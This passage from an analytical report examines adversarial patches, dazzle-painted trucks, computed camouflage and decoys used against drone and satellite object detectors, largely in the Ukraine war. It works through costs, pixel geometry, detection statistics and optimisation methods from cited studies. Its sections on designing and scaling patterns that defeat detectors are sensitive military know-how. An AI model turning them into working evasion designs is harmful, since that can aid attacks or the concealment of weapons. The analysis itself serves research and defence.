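| Skilled labour | Setting up the detector, then designing and comparing patches | $16,000 for four weeks at $100 an hour | For every new design |
| Field trial | Three cars, a camera drone, a crew and flight approval | $5,000 | For every round of trials |
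| Access to the model | Free, because the researchers trained the detector themselves | From nothing to millions | Whenever the model changes |

Excluding model access, fixed costs are $23,100, about 70% of which is skilled labour. Posters for ten vehicles add $350 in paper and fixings. Even if the labour estimate is four times too high, the engineer's time would still cost more than ten times as much as the posters.

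The total cost of paper and fixings overtakes the fixed costs at 660 vehicles. Coated paper would not survive much rain or driving. With printed vinyl, at the $300 a truck assumed earlier, the cost of materials overtakes the fixed costs at 77 vehicles. If retraining defeats the pattern, the attacker has to make a new design and replace the vinyl on every truck.

The $23,100 pays for a computed pattern instead of a random one. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the computed pattern reduced mAP to 6%, compared with 20% for the random one. An attacker with a tight budget might reasonably pay only for the $35 poster.

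Access to the model is the hardest cost to estimate. It is free if the detector is public, but the hypothetical $2 million theft in the earlier example would make every other cost negligible. An attacker can avoid the theft by designing the patch on a stand-in model, but the patch may not work once printed. Bagley and colleagues' patches fooled several detectors they weren't designed on in digital tests, but when the team repeated the tests physically, the results were too weak to report.

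Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and motion because flight approval and people's availability limited their field work. They published their code and data, so a later team need not write the software from scratch. AI coding tools may have cut the programming time further, but Woo and Lee report no labour hours, so their paper cannot show whether they did. Someone still has to photograph the site, stick down the sheets and fly the drone.

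### RAND's Jeep flights

RAND's researchers tested printed patches from greater heights and had far less success. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of the Jeep flights. The team hired a drone photographer, who shot 22 video sequences over a property in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The main patches were sheets of matte paper four feet square. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid some on the ground along its route. Designing most of the patches took 150,000 steps on a single desktop computer with a gaming graphics card.

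The two RAND publications describe the outcome differently. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at about 100 feet (30 metres), above which the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The accounts are compatible if they count different effects as success. In the examples from 100 feet, the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, so the patches disturbed the detection but hardly hid the vehicle. The 100-foot figure is therefore a generous estimate of the range at which these patches hid anything.

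In the digital tests, the larger patch cut the mAP of a detector trained to find Humvees from 71% to 2%, while a random patch had no effect. But average recall fell only from 77% to 73%, so the detector still found most of the Humvees, along with many false objects on the patch. Such a patch could waste an analyst's time, but it would do little to hide a vehicle.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the printed patches failed because they were the wrong scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, which corresponds to 48 metres on the ground. They printed it about 1.2 metres wide, roughly a fortieth of that width. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets still produced false detections, so the printing itself had not ruined the pattern.

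Hartnett and colleagues randomly varied the size of only one patch while designing it, and that patch did no better than the others. They designed the rest without simulating any changes of view. Their flights are therefore weak evidence about patches like those of Du and colleagues, who used varied views and photographs from the right height. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge the omission but suspect that even a much larger effort would struggle across a wide range of real conditions.

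### How many pixels a patch fills

The number of pixels across a patch is its width divided by the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, that distance is the camera's height divided by its focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues modelled a camera much like those on small commercial drones, with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a focal length of 711 pixels. From 50 metres up, each pixel covers 50 ÷ 711 = 0.070 metres, so the long side of an A0 sheet, 1.19 metres, spans 1.19 ÷ 0.070 = 17 pixels.

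| Sensor | Ground sample distance | Pixels along an A0 sheet | Pixels along a six-metre truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| This camera at 30 m | 4.2 cm | 28 | 142 |
| This camera at 50 m | 7.0 cm | 17 | 85 |
| This camera at 122 m | 17 cm | 7 | 35 |
| Satellite at 30 cm per pixel | 30 cm | 4 | 20 |

Woo and Lee's digital roof pattern is 200 by 160 pixels. From 50 metres, each camera pixel blends a block of about 12 by 13 pattern pixels into one colour, so only the coarse blotches remain visible. A 4K camera with the same field of view would put 51 pixels along the sheet and blend blocks of about 4 by 4. A higher-resolution camera therefore lets a patch work from farther away, but also gives the detector a clearer picture of the truck.

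The same formula helps explain the RAND result. A drone with a 1080p camera and this field of view would have to hover about 8 metres above the Jeep for the four-foot sheet to span the 160 pixels it had in the design.

A designer can give up fine detail to make a patch work from farther away. Bagley and colleagues grouped a patch's pixels into blocks of solid colour during optimisation, so that less would be lost to blur. Their best patch lowered a person detector's average precision to 16% in digital tests, compared with 25% for the older method. Their physical tests used life-size cardboard figures with the patch on a screen, at distances of only 2 to 9 metres, and the effect still tended to weaken as the camera moved back.

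A patch on top of its target can be much smaller than one designed to lie anywhere in a scene and draw the detector away from the vehicles around it. RAND's own patches are of the second kind, and their dimensions are probably why Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch on a real battlefield would have to be at least as large as a football field. The 160-pixel patch represents 48 metres on the ground, about the width of an American football field, and the 320-pixel version represents 96 metres, close to its length. TNO's small patch, which goes on the target and is a tenth of the aircraft's width and height, would be about 3 metres across on a 30-metre aircraft, though it has worked only in simulation.

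Suppose a pattern on the target must be 30 pixels wide, roughly what an A0 sheet fills from 30 metres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, it would have to be 9 metres wide, which is far smaller than a football field but still too large for a truck. A 30-pixel patch would fill the full 110 metres of a football field only if each pixel covered 3.7 metres. At that resolution a truck would be less than two pixels long, and the detector could not find it even without a patch. The football-field figure describes RAND's particular design. The team's more cautious conclusion, that a moving vehicle cannot carry a large enough patch against a distant sensor, is better supported.

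At long range, an airborne sensor also views the ground at a shallow angle. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet observes from 250 kilometres away. A long lens could make up for the distance, but the line of sight would meet the ground at less than 2 degrees, so an A0 sheet lying flat on a roof would be foreshortened to less than 4 centimetres. Against such a sensor, the pattern would have to go on the side of the vehicle.

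A strike drone's camera gets much closer to the target, because the drone flies into it. The A0 sheet spans 42 pixels of the example camera at 20 metres and 85 at 10 metres. The patch may still fail to protect the truck, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and its software has probably detected the truck long before then. A patch that starts to work at 30 metres has to make the software lose a target it is already tracking. A drone that approaches at a slant also gets a poor view of the roof. A test against strike drones should therefore start at the distance where the detector first finds a bare truck and cover the rest of the approach.

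### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues calculate that when an attack succeeds 99% of the time, the detector still picks up the target every 3.3 seconds. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in that time, so software could plausibly join the detections into a track.

That average holds however the failures are spread over time, but the regular spacing depends on frames failing independently. If they do, the chance that a patch hides the truck throughout a 10-second pass at 30 frames per second is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The table shows how this chance rises if each success or failure lasts for a set time before the next independent result.

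| How long each outcome lasts | Independent draws in 10 seconds | Chance of staying hidden at 99% success | Chance of staying hidden at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 300 | 5% | Practically zero |
| Half a second | 20 | 82% | 12% |
| Two seconds | 5 | 95% | 59% |
| The whole pass | 1 | 99% | 90% |

The same 99% can therefore describe a patch that almost always fails at some point in a pass or one that almost never does. The field results suggest that some causes of failure persist across frames. In the car park, the score fell to 0.21 of normal for the blue car in the shade and 0.75 for the white car in the sun, and neither the paint nor the shade changes from frame to frame. Shrestha and colleagues calculate their margins of error by vehicle because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent observations.

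Correlation between frames can also help the defender. Suppose the defender's software raises an alarm only after detecting the truck in three consecutive frames. If the patch works in 99% of frames and each frame is independent, the truck would drive for more than nine hours on average before triggering an alarm. If each outcome instead lasts two seconds, a single failure produces 60 consecutive detections, and the average wait falls to a little over three minutes.

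## Nets, dazzle paint and optimised camouflage patterns

A printed sheet on a car roof fills few pixels in a distant drone's image, which leaves little room for a pattern. Nets, paint and printed film can cover the whole vehicle, so far more of the pattern appears in the image. These methods require different amounts of knowledge about the detector. A net-maker needs none, someone who paints stripes on a truck relies on a guess about what the training images looked like, and someone who computes a pattern needs the model itself or a substitute model.

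### Nets and standard paint

A detector relies heavily on edges, such as the line of a cab roof or the dark gap under a chassis. Standard paint weakens those edges by lowering contrast. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a truck at 40 is half as bright as grass at 80, while a truck painted to reach 70 is only an eighth darker than the grass. Camouflage patterns add blotches that run across corners and panel joints, so the strongest edges no longer follow the truck's shape. A net also covers the wheels and windows, sags over the corners and breaks up the shadow. It keeps working when the defender installs a new model, unless that model was trained on pictures of netted trucks.

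The table estimates the cost of treating a truck 6 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high. The prices are rough assumptions in US dollars. A buyer should replace them with prices from supply contracts, after checking whether the price for nets also includes poles, repair kits and training.

| Treatment | Materials | Labour to apply it | Estimated cost per truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain net | 150 square metres at $10 | Crew time at every move | $1,500 |
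| White stripes over half the existing paint | 3.3 litres at $10 | 8 hours at $15 | $150 |
| Printed film over the whole body | 66 square metres at $15 | 40 hours at $15 | $1,600 |

The net costs about ten times as much as the stripes, but a crew can move it to another truck. If three soldiers need 20 minutes to put it up and 20 to take it down, two moves a day take four hours of labour, or $60 at the same wage. At that rate, handling costs as much as the net after 25 days. Nets that also suppress heat cost more.

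### Scoring camouflage with a detector

Camouflage designers usually measure a pattern by how long people take to find the target, which requires many observers and repeated trials. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025), TNO tested whether a detector could do this faster. The researchers used YOLOv4-tiny, a small public detector, without retraining it. They pasted a man in a camouflage suit into photographs of Dutch sand dunes and of Amsterdam, at many positions and sizes. Some suits had one flat colour and others an irregular fractal pattern, in colours taken from one of the two scenes. The researchers recorded the detector's confidence that the man was a person, with zero for a miss.

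In the dunes, a flat suit in dune colours scored 0.46 on average, and one in city colours scored 0.88. Matching the background mattered less in Amsterdam, where the flat suit scored 0.84 in city colours and 0.93 in dune colours.

Six people, including two of the study's authors, then searched for the man in 64 of the images. The researchers also measured how far from him each person could look and still recognise him. The detector's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.65 with search time and 0.76 with this recognition distance, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The detector therefore ranked the images in roughly the same order as people did.

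At close range, the detector often failed to recognise the man in the high-contrast fractal suit in dune colours in both scenes, although human observers could. In the city, the detector's confidence even rose as he moved farther away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the suit's dark blotches seemed to remove an arm or a leg. The detector needed to see most of a body, but people could recognise the man from parts of one.

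The team also filmed a man walking through a wood in a standard Dutch woodland uniform. The detector found him in the vast majority of the 950 frames, but the threshold was only 0.0001, so even extremely uncertain detections counted. On 14 of those frames, the detector's confidence still had a correlation of 0.58 with recognition distance, but its correlation with search time was too weak to distinguish from chance. The observers typically found him in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, so the test had no difficult cases on which the detector and people could have differed.

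A detector can score a new design in a fraction of a second, so a designer can test thousands of net or uniform patterns. But repeatedly picking the pattern with the lowest score optimises against that particular detector. The chosen pattern may exploit a peculiarity of YOLOv4-tiny, as the fractal suit apparently did, and fail to hide anyone from human observers.

### The striped trucks of 2026

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks covered in bold white markings. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two designs, one with fairly straight zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The white paint, possibly with some black, went over the usual dark green and covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from a 1917 British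 paint scheme that made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and course.

Ukrainian drones were attacking the trucks as part of a campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One Russian blogger wrote that the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene attack drone. An operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the Hornet then carries out the attack. According to RFE/RL, the drone reportedly costs $6,000, about as much as striping 40 trucks at the price estimated above.

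The stripes' effect depends on which of those steps they disrupt. Newdick presumes that the painters want to keep the software from flagging the truck during the search, but the blogger described the Hornet's AI as working in the last phase of flight. If an operator has already marked the truck, the software can follow the same patch of the image without recognising it as a truck, and bold stripes might even make that easier.

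Experts had good reasons to expect the paint to have some effect during the search. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that it makes a truck look unlike the detector's training data, and Geert De Cubber said that dazzle patterns would certainly affect a detector that had not trained on them. De Cubber added that developers can't simply make a military detector more tolerant, because a model that recognises military buses should not label school buses as military. Narrow training protects civilians, but it also makes the model more likely to miss a repainted truck. Humphreys expected any one design to work only briefly, because the defender could retrain on thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the painters could change the pattern, as they may have done with the swirls.

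Others doubted that the paint would work. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger who thought it unlikely to affect modern AI in attack drones, though he added that only combat would show whether it did. In the same article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, points out that stripes do not change how a truck looks to a thermal camera, so the paint offers very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat.

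Human operators are a further problem for the painters. Ukraine's defence-technology agency Brave1 told RFE/RL that a person always authorises strikes, and Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group in Texas, notes that people still fly the drones remotely. Newdick argues that the stripes are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a camera. Suppose, using invented figures, that software and people each find 60% of plain trucks, and that stripes lower the software's rate to 30% but raise the human rate to 80%. The paint then reduces the number of trucks found only if people do less than 60% of the searching.

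A detector could also learn to treat the stripes as a target. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a match would confirm the truck as hostile. Marijan warns that training too heavily on one pattern could make the software flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

None of these reports includes a detection rate for striped or plain trucks, or a count of strikes on either. Brave1 said it was adapting but declined to give specifics. Russian units considered the paint worth applying, but it cost only about $150 a truck, so they needed little evidence that it worked before trying it.

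The tyres on Russian bombers work the same way and cost even less, because the crews used discarded ones. Newdick dates them to about August 2023 and cites a satellite image showing them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base. His outlet, The War Zone, proposed that they were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare the view below with a stored picture. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command made a remark about such tyres in September 2024 that supports this explanation. However, she was giving an unclassified example in a discussion of AI models and data, and did not say how often the models failed or whether any missile had missed.

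The method suits a parked bomber better than a truck on the road. A bomber has a distinctive outline from above, it stays in one place for long periods, and tyres do not make it much more conspicuous at an air base whose location is already known. The crew can change the pattern just by rearranging the tyres, and Moore also observed that programmers could spend a great deal of time correcting for one pattern and gain very little once another appeared.

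### Camouflage computed from a model

Stripes can be any shape that the training images lacked. A designer with access to a model can instead search for the shapes that lower its scores most, using only colours that a soldier would wear. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes using such a search to design clothing patterns.

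The method scatters 256 seed points over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed military-style palette. Each pixel takes the colour of its nearest seed, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. The computer then moves the seeds to lower the detector's confidence. A sudden switch from one seed's colour to the next would give it no indication of which way to move them, so the method blends the colours slightly. The weight of seed *i* at pixel *p* is

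*w*ᵢ(*p*) = exp(−*d*ᵢ(*p*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ₖ(*p*)/*τ*),

where *d*ᵢ(*p*) is the distance from the pixel to the seed. With *τ* at 0.001, the nearest seed takes almost all the weight. The computer adjusts only 512 coordinates, compared with 196,608 colour values if it could change every pixel freely, and every result looks like camouflage.

The researchers designed the patterns against YOLOv10b and compared them with random patterns that had the same palette and number of seeds. The table gives average precision (AP), shown as a range where it differed between palettes.

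| Test | AP with a random pattern | AP with the optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted onto photographs of people, all palettes | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| On the clothes of computer-generated people, night palette | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| The same clothes in front of new backgrounds | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Pattern designed for pasting, but used on clothes in front of new backgrounds | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The fall from 0.70 to 0.26 was the largest among the five palettes on the original backgrounds; the other four lost between 0.32 and 0.36. The loss comes from the arrangement of the shapes, because the control pattern covers the same clothes in the same colours. Covering more of the body was not enough on its own. Patterns designed for pasting were only 0.06 to 0.08 better than random ones when the researchers put them on clothes, possibly because the designed patterns had been trained on far fewer images.

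The patterns transferred to other YOLO models, versions 9 to 12. The loss averaged 0.37 across models and palettes, ranging from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. Quaranta's tiled patterns for drones also transferred better than single patches, so wide coverage may help. However, all the Fraunhofer target models belonged to one family and were trained on the same public photographs. A military detector trained on drone footage would be a harder test.

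### What accurate colour adds to the cost

When the researchers kept the shapes of the Voronoi patterns but changed the palette, the patterns lost nearly all their effect and did about as well as random ones. A force that wants woodland, desert and urban versions therefore needs a separate search for each. The computing is cheap, but each version needs its own production run and stock.

Changing a single colour did less damage, and the effect depended on the change. In a woodland palette, making the darkest green more saturated made almost no difference. Lightening the same green until it was nearly lime raised AP by about 0.17, undoing roughly half of the optimisation's gain. Shifting another green towards cyan made the pattern more effective.

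A manufacturer would have to check each dye or paint batch against the colours in the design. If a colour meter costs $1,000 and test batches cost $2,000 for each palette, this adds $30 a truck over 100 trucks, which is small compared with the cost of the film. Keeping the colours right in the field could cost more. Dust lightens dark paint and sunlight fades it, so a crew might have to wash or replace a pattern that would still work as ordinary camouflage. The Fraunhofer team did not print any fabric and left colour calibration and physical tests to later work.

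### Model cars and projected paint

Several teams have put computed patterns on physical vehicles, though often on toy ones. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, designed a covering for an Audi electric car in a driving simulator. It cut the average precision of YOLOv3, whose parameters they had, from 90% to 2%. Average precision fell to between 6% and 28% on five detectors they had not used in the design. The team went through 20,000 images three times at about 0.14 seconds per step on one data-centre graphics card, so the run would have taken under two and a half hours even with one image per step.

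For its "real-world" test, the team printed the pattern for 1:24 scale models of the car, about 20 centimetres long. The detector found these more easily than the simulated cars, especially from low angles. The simulated cars were also easier to detect from ground level, where the wheels were visible and the uncovered tyres helped the detector find the car. The Russian painters may therefore have been sensible to stripe the tyres as well.

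Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, designed a covering to work on unknown detectors by optimising it against four dissimilar models at once. They found that adding a fifth model helped little. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detector's confidence below 50%. In simulation, the covering succeeded 77% of the time on the four design models and 80% to 82% of the time on others, so not knowing the target model did not lower this attack's success rate. The team then covered a 1:18 scale car in printed film and photographed it under varied conditions. The success rate fell by about ten percentage points, to between 66% and 73%.

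*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best physical result, but its test was the least realistic. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the project, which used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resemble their surroundings. For the physical test, the researchers projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, in near darkness, and photographed them with a phone. All 15 images fooled the detector, but with so few images, a true success rate as low as 82% could still produce that result.

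The 15 successes also depended on high detection thresholds, 0.948 for the overhead scenes and 0.806 for the ground-level ones. The team chose these values because they gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on ordinary images. Some of the camouflaged vehicles may have scored as high as about 0.7, so a detector with its threshold set at 0.5 could have flagged them.

Fang and colleagues describe the camouflage as stealthy to people, but their survey asked participants which edited vehicle best matched a reference style or looked most natural, and never asked them to search for a vehicle. One of their schemes gives cars in a car park the look of trees, and a car can match that style very well while still being obvious on tarmac.

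Tests on small models leave out several costs and causes of failure. A full-size car has 324 times the surface of a 1:18 model and 576 times that of a 1:24 model. The covering has to fit around door handles and over seams, and the driver has to see through the windows. To photograph a 1:18 car as it would look from 36 metres, the camera stands two metres away, with almost no haze or heat shimmer in between. The tests also leave out mud, vibration and fading. Fitting the film accurately is easier at full size, since a one-millimetre error on a 1:24 model corresponds to 24 millimetres on the car. Using a projector avoids the fitting problem but doesn't test whether paint can reproduce the colours in daylight. Du and colleagues filmed full-size cars, but with printed sheets on the roof or the ground, so their results do not show how a complete covering would perform.

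### Does ordinary camouflage affect detectors?

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) suggests that camouflage does almost nothing against a detector unless its pattern is optimised. The team used a computer to choose the pattern and position of small interlocking tiles, then had the design made into real clothing. In physical tests, the clothing hid the wearer from the detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had "almost no attack effectiveness". TNO's results appear to contradict this, since a suit in the right colours cut the detector's confidence by about half in the dunes.

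The contrast was less extreme in the digital tests by Wang and colleagues. Random, unoptimised camouflage hid the person from YOLOv5 in 12.8% of images, compared with 97.5% for the new design. In a separate test, random camouflage succeeded 17% of the time at three metres and 32% at nine metres. From the side, it succeeded in nearly half the images.

These figures do not show how much the camouflage contributed, because the tables have no row for plain clothes and a detector also misses some plainly dressed people, especially those who appear small in the image. The closest substitute is a person with one small printed patch, an early design that had little effect here. That person escaped detection in 12.6% of images overall, almost the same as with random camouflage. At three metres, people escaped detection 1.4% of the time with the patch and 17% with random camouflage. At nine metres,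 the figures were 28% and 32%. Random camouflage therefore seems to have added somewhere between nothing and 15 percentage points.

Differences in background explain much of the remaining disagreement. Wang and colleagues placed their digital figures in street scenes from a driving dataset, and tested the real clothes indoors and outdoors. Camouflage has little to blend into in these settings. TNO found something similar in Amsterdam, where matching the colours lowered the flat suit's score only from 0.93 to 0.84. The effect was large in the dunes, where the suit could resemble the sand and scrub. The two studies also measure different things. A test that records only whether the detector found the person would show no effect when confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.84.

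Neither study tested a net over a truck. A net hides a truck's outline and wheels, while a uniform can't hide a person's head and limbs. An aerial camera may also be much farther than nine metres from the truck. The finding in *AdvTiles* is therefore good evidence that a camouflage uniform won't hide someone from a nearby street camera, but weak evidence about a netted vehicle at the edge of a wood.

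Optimised camouflage can also lose its advantage over a random pattern. Wang and colleagues tested AdvCaT, an older clothing design built from Voronoi shapes. At three metres it hid the person in 65% of images, compared with 17% for random camouflage, but at nine metres it hid the person in only 29%, compared with 32% for random. It was also slightly worse than random when the camera's vertical angle was 15 degrees or more. *AdvTiles* still succeeded in 61% of images at nine metres and 89% at a vertical angle of 30 degrees.

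## Inflatable, wooden and flat-pack decoys

A decoy has to raise a detector's score for a fake vehicle, whereas nets, stripes and computed patterns lower its score for a real one. The decoy's builder needs no knowledge of the model. The defender has already trained it to respond to howitzers, so a good enough copy of a howitzer should trigger it. Engineers at the Ukrainian steelmaker Metinvest, who had never seen the weapons they copied, found the specifications on Google, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023).

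A decoy can also fool the person who checks the software's output, whereas a tank that a patch hides from software is still visible to anyone who looks at the image. Suppose, using invented figures, that software accepts 90% of a force's plywood guns as real and a reviewer accepts 90% of those, so 81% get through. If simple software accepts 80% of jets painted flat on concrete but a reviewer accepts only 10% of those, 8% get through, and the paint is worth using only against drones that nobody supervises.

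### From drainage pipe to printed panels

The cheapest Ukrainian decoys imitate little more than a weapon's shape. Volunteers from Zakarpattia, in western Ukraine, built copies of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher from metal, wood and plastic drainage pipe. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), their coordinator said the first ones cost about $78 to $104 each and later ones about $26. The group sent up to 200 to the front. Larger weapons take far more work to copy. The group's first copy of a D-20 howitzer, 14 metres long, took two months.

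The charity Reaktyvna Poshta supplies plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. The copies can be fairly crude because crews hide real towed guns so well that only the barrel sticks out, as Mezha's *Plywood artillery* explains. Builders therefore only need to get the barrel and the position around it right.

Metinvest builds its decoys to a higher standard, reproducing details down to the nuts and bolts. They cost from a few hundred to a few thousand euros each. ABC 17 News' *True to life but without the price tag* puts the company's M777 copy at under $1,000. The copy takes two weeks to build, so that price probably leaves out some of the labour.

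Chavez, in *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, gives a price range of $10,000 to $100,000 for inflatable decoys, with the Czech company Inflatech at the top. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of inflatable aircraft for sale on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces for as little as a few hundred dollars. One Chinese manufacturer advertises models that also mimic heat and radio signals, but the report does not link those features to the lowest prices.

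Britain makes decoys by printing photographs of its own equipment onto panels, which arrive flat-packed and take a few hours to assemble. Euromaidan Press, summarizing reporting by *The Times*, reports up to 30 decoys for each real vehicle sent to Ukraine. The summary gives no price.

| Decoy | Price of one | Shape and surface | Heat and radar return | Closest distance at which it reportedly looks real |
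|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stugna launcher of pipe and wood | $26 to $104 | Outline | None reported | Not stated |
| Plywood M777 | $500 to $600 | Painted outline | None reported | Not stated |
| Metinvest gun or radar | A few hundred to a few thousand euros | Fine detail | Extra metal and smoke bombs for heat; cut-up oil barrels as radar reflectors | Close up, to a reporter |
| Inflatable vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Shaped fabric | Heaters in some; radar emitters cost about $30,000 more | About 1,500 m for one model, according to its maker |
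| British printed copy | Not published | Photographs of the real vehicle | Heat emitters on the fake missiles of one system | 25 m, according to a British officer |

A more expensive decoy doesn't necessarily look more real. A Metinvest decoy howitzer costs a tenth as much as the cheapest inflatable in Chavez's range and apparently looks better up close. Buyers of inflatables are partly paying for portability. Metinvest (2023), in an adapted Wall Street Journal article, quotes Inflatech's chief executive as saying that a decoy Leopard tank folds into a backpack and that four fit in a civilian vehicle.

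Observers disagree about how easily drones expose decoys. Chavez writes that operators can spot inflatables fairly easily, because the rods that hold up the barrel cast shadows, the air pumps are visible, and fabric does not reflect light as steel does. The clearest sign of a decoy is a tank standing alone. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe much harder viewing conditions. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, and from altitude a moderately realistic decoy of a Patriot launcher looks the same as a real one. Both accounts are plausible, since one of the Russian inflatables Chavez describes was left in the open with little cover.

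### The maker's figures for a 44-kilogram Leopard

Fiorenza (2023), reporting from a Czech arms fair, gives Inflatech's unusually specific figures for its inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank. It weighs 44 kilograms and stays stable in winds of up to 15 metres per second. Two people can put it up or pack it away in 10 minutes (Chavez says four soldiers). The company lists an "optical granularity" of 0.2 metres, a thermal one of 0.6 metres and an electronic one of 4 metres. It also claims the decoy looks real when viewed from an RQ-20, a small reconnaissance drone, at about 1,500 metres.

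Fiorenza doesn't define granularity, but it presumably means the size of the smallest detail the decoy reproduces. If so, a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel is too coarse to show the details the decoy lacks. The small drone camera in the earlier example, with a focal length of 711 pixels, reaches 0.2 metres per pixel at a height of 0.2 × 711 = 142 metres, and below that it could start to pick up the missing details. A 4K camera with the same field of view could do so from about 427 metres. The electronic figure is much coarser at 4 metres, so a tank hull less than 8 metres long spans only two cells.

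The 1,500-metre claim comes without a description of the test, the camera's zoom or who judged the images. If the decoy did start to look fake at that distance, a strike drone flying at 20 metres per second would still have 75 seconds to break off its attack. A printed copy that looks real until the drone is 25 metres away would leave just over one second. Buyers should therefore ask at what distance observers, and the detector under test, first reject a decoy.

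### Nets, trenches and toilets

Russian troops are unlikely to attack a gun that stands by itself in a field. The BBC reports that a convincing position needs wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. Metinvest's workshop head told The Wall Street Journal that troops must dig trenches around a decoy and put it under a camouflage net, as they would with the real weapon. Army engineers do this work for Reaktyvna Poshta's decoy guns and also scatter rubbish around the site.

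This preparation can cost more than the decoy. With a plywood howitzer at $550, a net at the $1,500 assumed earlier for a truck, and six engineers each working four hours at $15 an hour, a position would cost $2,410. The howitzer accounts for less than a quarter of that. Using an old net or a site that a real gun has just left would reduce the cost. One Ukrainian officer told the BBC that troops remove mortars quickly after firing and put decoys in their place, which gives the decoy a real firing position at almost no cost.

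Transport affects the choice of material. Plywood decoys fit in a pickup. Allies have supplied steel copies of the M777, but only a truck can tow them, and heavy vehicles attract drones on the way to the front.

Plywood decoys are cheap to repair because a drone that would wreck a real gun's machinery may only punch a hole in the wood. Pavlo Narozhny, founder of the charity Reaktyvna Poshta, told the BBC that one copy, nicknamed Tolya, had survived at least 14 hits by Lancet attack drones, while Mezha reports 16. At 14 hits, the $550 purchase price is about $39 a hit, plus sticky tape, screws and the soldiers' time. However, Tolya has survived more hits than any of the charity's other decoys, and inflatables are much easier to destroy.

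The most convincing decoys need people nearby. Alexander and Burlison describe Ukrainian teams that stay close to fake Patriot batteries, move the launchers and radar around, and tend to the wreckage after a strike so that the Russians believe they hit something valuable. The real batteries limit their own radar and radio emissions, which helps because a silent decoy would stand out if they transmitted regularly. False radio traffic could make a decoy more convincing, but it requires more equipment and operators. A decoy's purchase price also leaves out the risk to the crews, who work beside something the enemy is meant to attack.

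### What keeps the US Army from copying Ukraine

US Patriot units mostly protect themselves by moving between positions. Alexander and Burlison argue that these units could adopt Ukraine's methods but lack the equipment, training and permission. A Patriot battery's official equipment list has no materials for building or using decoys, and the Army's publication on air defence techniques has one sentence on decoys.

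Getting permission to use decoys is the less obvious obstacle. Army doctrine lets commanders use deception to protect their own operations, but someone at least two levels higher must approve the plan. For a battery, that would be the brigade, but air defence brigades usually work directly for the joint force commander, so in practice a division or corps commander decides. Ukrainian brigades, and sometimes single batteries, run their own decoys and can suit them to the site. A unit moving with front-line troops may use a few rough copies, while one guarding a fixed site can build better ones over time.

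The two officers want the Army to delegate approval to battalion and battery commanders, give them broken equipment and building materials, and include decoys in training. Scrap parts cost little, so most of the expense would be soldiers' time. If a US force bought thousands of inflatables without changing the approval rules, it would probably leave many of them in storage.

### Drawing fire and fooling a classifier

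There is good evidence that decoys in Ukraine have drawn fire. The head of Metinvest's workshop said in 2023 that Russian forces had struck about half of the 250 decoys the company had supplied. Metinvest keeps wreckage of the attacking drones, including a Lancet and an Iranian-made model that hit fake radars. Ukrainska Pravda cites a Washington Post report that Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at wooden copies of the US-made HIMARS rocket launcher.

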